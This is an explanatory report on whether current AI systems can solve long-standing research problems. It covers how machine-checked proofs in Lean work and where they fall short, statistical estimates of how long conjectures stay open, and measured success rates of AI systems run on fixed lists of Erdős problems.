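# Can current AI systems solve research problems that resisted people for decades?

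## What counts as a hard open problem, a current AI system and a solution

Mathematicians keep lists of unanswered questions, some of them very old. Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis about the spacing of the prime numbers, in 1859. In 2025 large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code) began to answer small questions from these lists, and by late 2026 they had answered a few of the best known. How far that ability reaches depends a good deal on which problems count as hard, which systems count as current, and what counts as a solution.

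### Old problems and hard problems

An open problem is a precisely stated question that no published argument has settled. Precision matters because near misses are common. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) excludes any paper that doesn't answer the specific questions in the official description, however close its subject. For two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and the P versus NP problem about the limits of computation, the institute will evaluate an answer in either direction. For the others, a counterexample may show only that the problem needs rewording, in which case the institute can pay a small separate prize and the problem stays open. In physics, the definition suits questions that theorists have put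 into mathematical form, such as the Yang–Mills problem on the Clay list. It is less suited to questions like the nature of dark matter, which can't be answered without measurements.

A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but he could not prove that the method always settles there. The question stayed open for 42 years, until Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered it in October 2025 with ChatGPT's help. Ryu had tried the problem a few times before. He told Quanta Magazine, for its article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that he knew about ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. In a more extreme case, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, led five mathematicians to an unexpected regular structure in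 the networks that arise from shuffling a deck of cards. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, described the structure as "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose", but nobody had been looking for it.

Hours spent directly on the Riemann hypothesis would understate the effort put into it. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, many experts gave it little direct time because they saw no path to a proof. But many published theorems start by assuming it, and in 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported a computer check of trillions of individual cases, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts. Mathematicians often work on a great problem indirectly, through special cases, weaker versions and theorems that depend on it. The written record of these partial results and dead ends is better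 evidence that a problem is hard than the date it was posed.

The distinction between neglected and hard problems matters for judging AI, because a system that can work cheaply through a long list will solve the neglected ones first. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist who has worked with several of these systems, told Quanta that they were good at finding "low-hanging fruit" and that their successes were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". The number of old problems solved is therefore little evidence of how AI does on the hard ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a fixed collection of unsolved problems partly so that successes can be compared with the number of problems attempted. It sorts the problems by significance with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians.

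Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also distinguishes problems that known techniques can solve from problems that need new theory. Epoch judged that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. But nobody can tell for certain which kind a problem is until it has been solved.

### Current AI systems

In December 2026, "current AI systems" covers models that anyone can use, models that only their developers can use, and large groups of either kind working together. The answer to this report's question can differ among these three.

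A released model is one that the public can use, usually for a fee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a released model when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used it in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. Scientific American reported that OpenAI credited such a model with its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used an internal version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he announced in November, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

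Outsiders can run a released model on the same problem again, try it on other problems and count the failures. For an internal model, they mostly have to rely on the developer's account of the successes it chose to announce. A paying user and an employee of the laboratory could therefore get different answers in the same week about whether AI can solve a given problem. This gap in access is not new. Quanta noted in its account of the 2025 and early 2026 results that AlphaEvolve was not open to the public, and that a group of university mathematicians, working with two people then at Google DeepMind, combined a public system, DeepThink, with a private one, FullProof.

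Current systems also differ in scale. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can use tools, execute code and exchange messages, and a developer can run many agents at once. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents at Anthropic spent eleven days translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s, into a form that a computer can check. According to Port's commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, OpenAI's fluid result took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $10 million or more in computing and electricity. A success on that scale is evidence of what a model can do with a large budget, and someone with an ordinary subscription to the same model might make no progress.

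### Who did the work

Three levels of contribution are worth separating.

- In an **autonomous result**, the central argument or object came from the AI system, and people only posed the problem and checked the answer.
- In a **co-developed result**, people chose the approach and the AI system supplied named, essential steps.
- In an **assisted result**, the mathematics came from people, and the AI system did supporting work such as writing search code, checking drafts or finding references.

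According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, claimed in December 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry with no human input. His paper labelled every paragraph as human or AI writing and linked to the prompts. Ryu's work on Nesterov's method was closer to co-development. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were sometimes correct and useful. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back. He had a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

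Many cases are hard to label. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues asked a Gemini-based system to prove a simple case of a statement about spheres inside certain geometric spaces. The proof was clear enough for them to see how the general case ought to go. They sketched that argument and the system filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked Quanta's reporter, and he did not have an answer. The result is co-developed by the definitions above, since the first proof was an essential step, but those definitions don't determine who should get credit for the idea.

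Descriptions of the same event can also conflict. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) treats OpenAI's fluid paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, based on the paper's own acknowledgement, but Port says the mathematicians coordinated the process without shaping its content. The word "autonomous" deserves the most scrutiny when a developer applies it to its own model, because the developer benefits from the claim. Prompts and transcripts, like those Schmitt published, are the best evidence of whether a model worked autonomously.

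### How Lean works

Language models make mistakes in fluent prose, and an expert can take weeks to refute a false proof. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step of a proof, removes much of that burden. A proof written in such a language is called a formal proof. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, observed that both of that September's rival projects on fluid equations relied on Lean.

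A complete Lean proof can be two lines long:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any natural numbers *a* and *b*. The second line is the proof, which applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library, to *a* and *b*. Lean checks that this yields exactly the statement on the first line. If the proof had used the corresponding theorem about multiplication, Lean would have rejected the file. Lean has checked the library theorem's own proof in the same way, and so on down to the definition of addition and the basic rules of logic. It checks a proof with millions of lines the same way.

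The part of Lean that makes the final check is a small program, the kernel. Its approval means that the proof really does establish the formal statement, given the axioms in use. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that this approval leaves open:

- **Extra axioms.** Mathlib, the large shared library of formal mathematics, rests on three standard axioms. An author can declare more, and so assume what the proof was supposed to show. A one-line command lists every axiom behind a theorem.
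- **Shortcuts.** The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it inherits the hole. Certain other commands hand part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger program to have to trust.
- **The statement.** The kernel has no access to what people meant by the problem. It checks the proof against the code on the page.

A program can search for the first two faults. The third is a failure of statement fidelity, meaning that the theorem in the formal code is not the problem people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definition of subtraction, but not under the usual one. A mismatch like this could easily go unnoticed in a long statement about smooth functions or infinite sums.

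In a similar case in May 2025, González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced on Lean's discussion forum a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Michael Rothgang replied by quoting a comment from the file that marked the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub. A theorem about a placeholder can pass every check without showing anything about prime numbers.

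People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it uses. The amount of reading varies. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and in Anthropic's project the one-line statement of the goal was the only Lean that people wrote. The Riemann hypothesis needs the zeta function, which is hard to define. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built that theory in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. They also used the theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which is decent evidence that the definitions are correct. When Alpöge released his proof in November 2026, checkers could compare it with a statement that other people had written before there was any proof to fit it to. This is the safest arrangement, and the riskiest is one in which the same AI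 system writes both the statement and the proof and nobody else reads the statement.

### Four meanings of "solved"

A problem is **machine-checked** when a formal proof passes a proof assistant's kernel. The term doesn't cover who has read the statement being proved, so a machine check is strongest when someone independent has confirmed the statement too. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day.

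A problem is **accepted by experts** when specialists with no stake in the claim have studied the argument and endorse it. Experts can catch things that a proof assistant's kernel cannot, such as a result that was already in the literature or a proof of a slightly different statement. They also miss errors in long arguments that a kernel would find, so VibeMathed, a public catalogue of AI results in mathematics, ranks neither check above the other. It is important that the experts are independent. When Claude produced a new result about the zeta function in the summer of 2026, the mathematicians who examined it worked for Anthropic, so their check was not independent. Readability also matters. In August 2026 Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that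 it was poorly written.

A solution is **eligible for a prize** when it meets the conditions set by whoever offers the money. The Clay Institute's process is deliberately slow. The institute accepts no direct submissions, so a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a published refereeing process. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, which the institute judges from articles, conferences and awards. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It can also share the prize with someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution.

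The current rules date from 2018 and mention neither formal proofs nor AI. They let the institute relax its conditions on the publication if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a machine check might well lead them to say so. The two-year wait has no such exception, so unless the institute changes the rules, no solution announced in the autumn of 2026 can earn a prize before the autumn of 2028. In early December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* relayed remarks by the institute's president, Martin Bridson, who said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do. According to Port, OpenAI does not intend to claim the money for its fluid result. The absence of a prize is therefore weak evidence that a problem remains unsolved.

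Finally, a solution is **understood** when people can follow why it works and use its ideas elsewhere. This can happen long after a problem is solved in the other senses. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge did not yet understand every argument in his own proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), called the announcement of a formally verified proof historic and expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compared the proof to a helicopter flight to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

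Her objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. Once a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, the theorems that assumed it become unconditional, even if nobody can follow the proof. But mathematicians can hardly reuse the proof's ideas on other problems until they have extracted them from the code.

Early in 2026, Tao was still describing AI systems as little jumping robots, "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". Since then, AI systems have played a large part in announced results on the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, the six-dimensional sphere, the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. There are now enough proofs, checks and failed attempts to examine whether such systems can solve hard problems using evidence rather than prediction.

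## How long hard problems stood before AI

The time mathematicians took to solve famous conjectures without AI is a natural baseline for the AI results of 2025 and 2026. A few researchers have estimated this time at very roughly a century, though the figure depends heavily on which conjectures they count.

### Studies of conjecture lifetimes

In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and looked up when they were proposed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. To estimate how long conjectures stay open, the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging only the solved conjectures would have given too low a figure, because it would have left out those that had lasted longest.

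A survival curve shows the share of conjectures still open at each age. To calculate it, take each age at which mathematicians solved a conjecture and find the fraction that remained open. If 50 conjectures reached the age of 30 unsolved and mathematicians solved one that year, the fraction is 49/50. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the share still open at that age. Conjectures that are open today count only up to their present age. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reported that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, and summarised this as a half-life of about 100 years.

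A half-life is the time in which mathematicians solve half of a set of open problems. On an exponential curve, half the problems remain after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The hazard rate is the chance that someone solves a still-open problem within the next year. For a half-life of *H* years:

- share still open after *t* years = 2^(−*t*/*H*)
- hazard rate = 1 − 2^(−1/*H*)

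With a half-life of 100 years, an open conjecture has about a 0.69% chance of being solved in any given year. This makes the strong assumption that the chance is the same for a conjecture from last year and one from 1700.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia, so their estimate is not fully independent. They began with about 160 conjectures and found firm dates for 144, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. Their preferred model was also exponential, with open conjectures being settled at a rate of 1% a year. They describe this as an average wait of 100 years, which corresponds to a half-life of 69 years because a few conjectures last for centuries and pull the average up.

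Hisano and Sornette had little confidence in the model. Three other families of curves fitted about as well, and the two chose the exponential for its simplicity. They also thought mathematics had changed too much over the centuries for a single curve to mean much. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. Most conjectures are therefore recent, and any recent conjecture that has already been solved must have been solved quickly, so solved problems make long waits look rarer than they are.

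The same paper shows how easily these rates lead to bad forecasts. In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland, writing in New Scientist, used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. One reader objected that a sample of solved problems was biased. Hisano and Sornette, who said that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, got 41%. But a constant rate of 1% a year gives the same figure without that adjustment, for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024 (1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41). By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. In an exponential model, the time already passed doesn't affect the chance of a future solution, so the chance for the remaining twelve years was only about 11%, and nobody solved the problem in that time.

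### The Millennium problems as a worked example

The Clay Institute named its seven problems in May 2000, 25.6 years before the end of 2025. With a half-life of 100 years, the expected number of solutions in that period is

7 × (1 − 2^(−25.6/100)) = 7 × 0.163 ≈ 1.1

The only Millennium Prize problem solved before then was the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003 and later declined the prize, as Physics Today's *Has another Millennium Prize math problem been solved?* (2010) recounts. At the historical rate of 0.0069 solutions per problem per year, the six remaining problems would produce about 0.04 solutions a year, or one about every 24 years. The two solutions announced in the autumn of 2026 were far above that rate.

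The predicted number of solutions, 1.1, is close to the actual number, one, but seven problems over a quarter of a century are too few for this to be strong evidence for the estimated half-life. If the true half-life for problems of this kind were 50 years, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that mathematicians would have solved one or none of the seven. If it were 300 years, there would be about a one-in-three chance that they would have solved at least one. The Clay Institute also chose problems that had already defeated many people, so a rate taken from a general list of conjectures may well be too high for them.

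### Does the chance fall with age?

A constant hazard rate conflicts with the intuition that a problem that has lasted 300 years will probably last a good while longer. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a blog post by Lipton and Ken Regan (2019), quantifies the conflict. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random moment in its life, there is a 75% chance that the moment falls in the first three quarters of that life, in which case the conjecture will last at least another third of its present age. A conjecture aged 87 therefore has a 75% chance of surviving another 29 years. A constant rate of 1% a year gives nearly the same result (0.99^29, or just under 75%), but the gap grows as the conjecture ages. At 300 years, the random-moment argument still gives a 75% chance of another century, while the constant rate gives 37%.

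Lipton and Regan did not resolve the conflict, but they noted that data supported the constant rate, while the opposing view had only a generic argument. The oldest problems are still hard to reconcile with a constant rate. The honeycomb conjecture, that a hexagonal grid divides a plane into equal areas with the least total perimeter, was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999.

Laplace's rule of succession also gives older conjectures a lower chance of resolution. It assigns a conjecture that has been open for *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2023) compiled 206 open conjectures with their dates to test the rule. The rule predicted that mathematicians would resolve between 6 and 16 of them within three years, by about the start of 2026. A constant rate of 0.69% a year would predict about four.

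The choice between Laplace's rule and a constant rate matters little for the most famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old in 2025, and Laplace's rule gives it a 0.6% chance per year of being resolved, close to the constant rate. The two differ much more for young conjectures. Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old conjecture an 8% chance.

### What the lists leave out

All of these datasets consist of conjectures that people remembered. Between the wars, mathematicians in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, wrote problems into a shared notebook called the Scottish Book. According to MacTutor's *The Scottish Book*, people solved several on the spot or soon afterwards and wrote in the answers. Another, for which Stanisław Mazur offered a live goose in 1936, stayed open until 1972. Lists of notable conjectures rarely include the problems that were solved quickly, so the typical wait looks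 longer than it was.

Hisano and Sornette found signs of this gap in their own data, which held too few conjectures that had stayed open for between a few years and a few decades. Bergal raised the same concern, that especially hard conjectures may be more notable, but she also listed biases that work the other way. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were eventually solved, and conjectures that were solved recently. Both biases would make the half-life look too short. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is.

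A list of problems fixed in advance avoids most of the trouble with memory. In 1965 group theorists meeting in the village of Kourovka, near Sverdlovsk, started a notebook of open problems, and its editors have tracked every problem since. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), which reached its 21st issue in 2026, reports that more than three quarters of the problems from the first two issues have been solved. AI systems have hardly affected that count, since only one of those solutions is confirmed to have come from AI. Solving three quarters of the problems in 60 years implies a half-life of at most 30 years.

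Mathematicians can also work through a list of problems much faster than that. In 1982 the geometer William Thurston published 24 questions about three-dimensional spaces, and by 2012 mathematicians had resolved 22 of them, a half-life of about eight years. A few of the questions called for software rather than proofs, and Thurston had chosen the list to guide a young and active field.

The Millennium calculation comes out differently under each of these rates:

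| Basis for the rate | Half-life (years) | Chance per year | Expected from seven problems, May 2000 to 2025 | Expected from six problems in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered conjectures, 2020 list, rounded | 100 | 0.69% | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Remembered conjectures, 2020 list, fitted curve | 117 | 0.59% | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Remembered conjectures, 2012 list | 69 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| Kourovka problems from the 1960s | 30 or less | 2.3% or more | 3.1 or more | 0.14 or more |

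The Kourovka rate is the better guide for ordinary research questions. The rates from remembered conjectures are better for famous problems, because they describe questions that became famous by staying unsolved. Even at the Kourovka rate, one of the six remaining Clay problems would be solved only about once every seven years.

Most open problems that people now bring to AI systems are much younger than the famous ones. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and select those whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI. The selected preprints named 717 open problems. Proposal dates were available for 329 of these, and only 92 of those 329 were proposed before 2000.

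A problem listed as open can already have been solved. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of the problems left by Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open on 31 October 2025. According to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Some of the answers had been in print for decades, so those problems had gone unsolved for much less time than the listing suggested.

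### Dates and durations

| Problem | First stated | Settled | Years | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (the densest way to stack spheres) | 1611 | 1998 | 387 | Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 1637 | 1994 | about 357 | Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor |
| Four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map) | 1852 | 1976 | 124 | Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken |
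| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 | Grigori Perelman |
| Heawood conjecture (colouring maps on other surfaces) | 1890 | 1968 | 78 | Gerhard Ringel and John Youngs |
| Burnside conjecture (groups of odd order) | 1902 | 1962 | 60 | Walter Feit and John Thompson |
| Weil conjectures (counting solutions of equations) | 1949 | 1973 | 24 | Pierre Deligne |
| Adams conjecture (topology) | 1963 | 1971 | 8 | Daniel Quillen |
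| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 | LIGO detectors |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 | Two experiments at CERN |

The dates for the Heawood, Burnside, Weil and Adams conjectures come from *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The range from 8 to 387 years is roughly what an exponential curve would predict, since it allows for many short waits and a few very long ones. But these are well-known examples, and averaging them would be a mistake.

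The end dates are also partly a matter of choice. Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but its referees could not certify all the computer calculations. He and a team finished a formal proof in 2014, and the problem lasted 403 years if that proof is taken as the end.

A physics problem can stay open for decades because it needs a new theory or a new instrument. Finding the Higgs boson mostly required a new instrument. In 1964, Peter Higgs and others proposed a field that gives other particles their mass, which implied a new particle. The theory did not predict that particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies, and more theoretical work could not have replaced the collisions they needed. They found the particle in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator that had begun colliding protons less than three years earlier.

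Physicists needed both theoretical work and new instruments before they could detect gravitational waves in 2015. Albert Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, but for about four decades theorists disagreed over whether they were real or a product of the choice of coordinates. In 1936 Einstein himself argued for a time that they did not exist. Arguments presented at a 1957 conference in Chapel Hill persuaded most of the doubters that the waves carry energy. The next 58 years went mainly into building detectors that could register a change much smaller than a proton in an arm four kilometres long. Theoretical work also continued, and until 2005 nobody could reliably simulate two black holes merging, the kind of event LIGO later detected. A very capable reasoning system in 1916 might have saved much of the first 41 years, but it could have shortened the rest only by helping people design and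 build the detectors sooner.

### Why problems last

People have several explanations for why some mathematical problems stay unsolved for so long, and these lead to different predictions about AI. It helps to imagine a system that does a vast amount of competent work with known methods but never invents a new one.

Such a system would not help with a problem that can't be solved until someone develops a new concept. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on the theory of elliptic curves and modular forms, which mathematicians built up over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, mostly for other reasons. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture depends on Ricci flow, a way of smoothing out curved spaces. Richard Hamilton introduced it in 1982, so nobody could have used it during the conjecture's first 78 years, however many hours they had.

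A new method can also settle several problems at once. In a comment on Lipton's post, Ivan Gusev objected that the statistics ignored which tools were available. He suspected that the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and fades afterwards. Thurston's list fits this description well. Ian Agol, building on work by Daniel Wise, settled four of the 24 questions in 2012 and 2013. If Gusev is right, a steady 1% a year is an average over long periods with few solutions and short periods with many, and is a poor estimate for the years just after a new tool appears.

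Some problems stayed open because they required more work than people could do by hand. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the error in it eleven years later. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof kept Kempe's basic plan but needed a computer to work through well over a thousand configurations. Similarly, László Fejes Tóth showed in 1953 how to reduce the Kepler conjecture to a finite calculation, but it was far too long to do by hand. In both cases people had much of the plan decades before they could carry it out, and a system that added only labour would have been very useful to them.

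Other problems last because few people are qualified to work on them. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who tried AlphaEvolve on problems from many fields with Tao and others, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of their results in a few months. His group got comparable results in a day or two, though it lacked expertise in many of those areas. For problems like these, a system that adds only labour should shorten the wait roughly in proportion to the hours of competent work it adds.

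AI should solve neglected problems fastest. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of the hardest-looking Erdős problems that remained open, describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure, forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular, and solvable with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. It makes an exception for some, most notably problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presents solutions to eight of the notebook's questions. One of them had been in print since 1969, but its age alone doesn't show whether it was hard or neglected.

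The disagreement can be quantified for the six Clay problems that were open at the end of 2025. Suppose AI systems multiply the competent work on them by ten. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to work, the half-life falls from 100 years to 10, and the expected number of solutions rises from 0.04 a year to 0.4. If all six require concepts that nobody has yet, the expected number stays at 0.04 a year until a person or an AI system supplies one.

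History provides limited evidence on whether extra labour helps solve famous problems. The number of mathematicians grew enormously over the period that Hisano and Sornette studied, yet a constant rate of solution fits their data tolerably well. This could mean that extra labour does little, but the number of conjectures grew at about the same pace, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may hardly have changed. Nobody has recorded how many hours people spent on each problem in each year, so the constant rate doesn't rule out that labour matters a great deal.

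## Success rates when AI systems are run on fixed lists of open problems

Researchers can measure an AI system's success rate on open problems only if they choose the list beforehand and count the failures. Several groups did this between December 2025 and September 2026, mostly with problems posed by Paul Erdős. In each of the three main Erdős trials, the system solved fewer than 3% of the problems it tried, although the last list was much harder than the first two.

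Announcements of successes usually leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* summarises a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which Tao said they also tend to leave out the cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. A careful trial can report most of this information along with the failures.

### The Erdős problem database

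Thomas Bloom started erdosproblems.com in 2023 to collect questions that Erdős had posed across decades of papers. The number of open problems on the site changes slowly because Bloom keeps adding problems even as others are solved. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems on 1 September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. The number of solved problems had risen from 420 at the end of October 2025 to 565.

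Some of those answers were old ones that had only just been found. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open on the Erdős Problems site. Interest in the site rose sharply, and Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track what AI systems contributed. Some of the site's problems are obscure, but others are central to whole subfields.

### Google DeepMind's run on 700 problems

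From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia, built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported how many answers survived each stage of checking:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
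| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| New, at least in part | 4 |

Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and a component of the system checked them and rejected 488 of the 700. The team did not have enough people to read them all, so it could have missed correct answers among those rejected.

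Fifty of Aletheia's 63 correct answers solved a different question from the one intended. In some cases the website, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition, which made the question too easy. More often, Aletheia used a different meaning of a technical term from the one the site intended, because it hadn't been given the site's conventions.

In five of the remaining 13 answers, Aletheia identified a solution already in print. In four more, it seems to have worked out a solution that people later found was already in the literature. The other four answers were new. Aletheia fully solved problems 652 and 1051, and answered one part each of 654 and 1040. The success rate is therefore 1.9% (13/700) for correct answers of any origin and 0.6% (4/700) for new ones.

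The number of new solutions fell as people kept searching the literature, and none of the reductions came from an error in the mathematics. The team counted nine at one stage, claimed five in the paper's first version, and claimed four in the revised version of February 2026. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives the figure as five.

Feng and colleagues thought none of the four merited a research paper by itself, and they compared some to student exercises. They rated problem 1051 highest. It asks whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational if the denominators grow fast enough. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof, and one rejected it because Aletheia had called an important step standard without proving it. The graders never agreed, so the team published a proof from another run. People and AI systems later extended the result in a research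 paper, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the paper's main theorems and their proofs into 8,513 lines of Lean.

### Erdős 333 and 728

Problem 333 became the best-known case of a supposedly new solution that was already in print. It concerns sets of whole numbers that make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Given such a set *A*, is there always a set *B*, with far fewer than √*N* members up to any large *N*, such that every number in *A* is the sum of two members of *B*? In the weeks after DeepMind's run, people on social media credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving this problem, and some thought it was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved alone.

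The answer to the question is no, and it follows from a theorem that Erdős and D. J. Newman published in 1977, three years before Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the question in print. Erdős seems not to have noticed the connection. The theorem says that for almost every choice of *n* numbers up to *N*, *B* needs at least *n*/log *N* or ½√*N* members, whichever is smaller. If *n* is about *N*^0.6 and *N* is large, the smaller is ½√*N*, so *B* can't have far fewer than √*N* members. Placing finite sets of this kind further and further apart produces an infinite set *A* for which no sparse *B* works.

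Aletheia's answer followed the 1977 argument and cited the paper only in its last line. This citation was enough for DeepMind's team to correct the record on Bloom's site. A Lean check would not have shown that the result was old.

The AI solution to Problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, has held up better. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, formalized it in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) still treats the problem as having been open, though minor and within reach of known methods. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and also worked on the DeepMind study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The proof appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance.

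In other cases the origin of an argument is unclear. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. Aletheia's reasoning mentioned the paper's sequel many times but never the paper itself. Feng and colleagues suspect that the system reproduced something from its training data without identifying the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". This is hard to rule out for any AI result whose component ideas are in the literature.

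### AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements

DeepMind avoided most of the grading work in its next large trial by requiring proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems written in Lean.

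The user supplies a Lean file that states the problem and leaves the proof blank. A Gemini model edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error messages guide the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, called an episode, the model records lessons for the next one. The full version runs several of these provers at once and ranks their partial proofs so later episodes can build on the promising ones. It can also pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems. The researchers gave up on any statement still unresolved after 3,000 episodes.

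AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Lean checked the proofs, and experts on the team checked that each statement matched the original problem. The nine statements come from seven problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the system unambiguously resolved four of these: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Whether it resolved problem 741 depends on which definition of density Erdős meant. Problems 12 and 138 remain open because it proved only parts or variants of them.

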